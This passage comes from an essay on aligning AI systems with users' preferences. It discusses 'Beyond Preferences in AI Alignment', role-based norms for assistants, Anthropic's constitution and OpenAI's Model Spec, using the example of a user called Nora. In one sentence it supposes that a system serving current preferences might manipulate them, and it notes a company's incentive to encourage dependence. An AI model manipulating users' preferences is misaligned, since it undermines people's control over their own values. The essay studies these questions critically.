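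The pupils of 2046 are in a weak position in any such bargain because they cannot offer or threaten anything. They depend on the participants who care about them.

### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should not treat preferences as the target, because people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, which makes preferences only evidence of what matters to them. They accept that a system could follow informed preferences when a person changes their mind by learning facts or thinking harder, as in the case of Nora's mistake about the strip. The system might infer what someone would come to want by using a model of how people reason with limited time and attention.

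People's preferences can also change when they practise an art until they love it, or get used to oppressive or addictive surroundings. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so asking what the person would want with more information doesn't show which to follow. A system that simply served current preferences might also manipulate those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that it is far from clear how engineers could put Yudkowsky's principle into practice.

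They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and think developers already do something like this. When people rate a chatbot's answers during training, they usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than which ones they would personally enjoy. A good general-purpose assistant would admit that it is unsure what a person wants and help them with a hard choice without pretending to know the best option. It would let the person's values change without manipulating them, and might refuse to harm others on the person's behalf. Such an assistant would show Nora the map and leave the vote to her, as the conditions for acting on another person's behalf also require.

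When an AI system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate the norms it follows. They reject adding up everyone's preferences, because those preferences may have no common scale and because a system that planned for all of humanity would concentrate enormous power. Where no agreement exists, they suggest using norms that people would agree to. This again relies on idealised preferences, and it faces Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. But it uses them more modestly, since predicting that drivers would accept a speed limit near a school is easier than predicting how each of them would want to live after full reflection.

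### What developers ask of their systems

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how its Claude models should treat users, is close to the good-assistant approach. Carlsmith, who had doubted the authority of idealised selves, wrote significant parts of it. Anthropic wants Claude to consider what a user is asking for, the goal behind the request and the user's long-term wellbeing. For example, a person who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. If the user wants a fix that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude should voice its concerns and then try to do what they asked.

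Anthropic comes closest to premise 4 in its rule about dependence, which allows users to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if they have said they want to become a better programmer, writing it all for them may not be in their interest. Anthropic also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, as Berlin feared rulers would do, and tells Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

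An AI system can easily ask users what they want during a conversation, so it rarely needs to act on a guess about what they would prefer on reflection. A company that earns money when people use its product also has a reason to guess that they would endorse relying on it. What users say about their own aims is therefore better evidence than the company's guess about what they would want on reflection.

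OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec* (2025). When publishing it in October, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how AI treats them so that they can question it. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for a user like Nora, who might ask for help campaigning for the high street, assuming the barrier can wait. An assistant that knew about the sale could correct her and then help with whichever campaign she chose.

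The same update added detail on how assistants should behave in relationship-like conversations with teenagers. Reflective preferences are a poor guide there, because what a fifteen-year-old will endorse at thirty-five depends partly on the habits and attachments that such conversations encourage.
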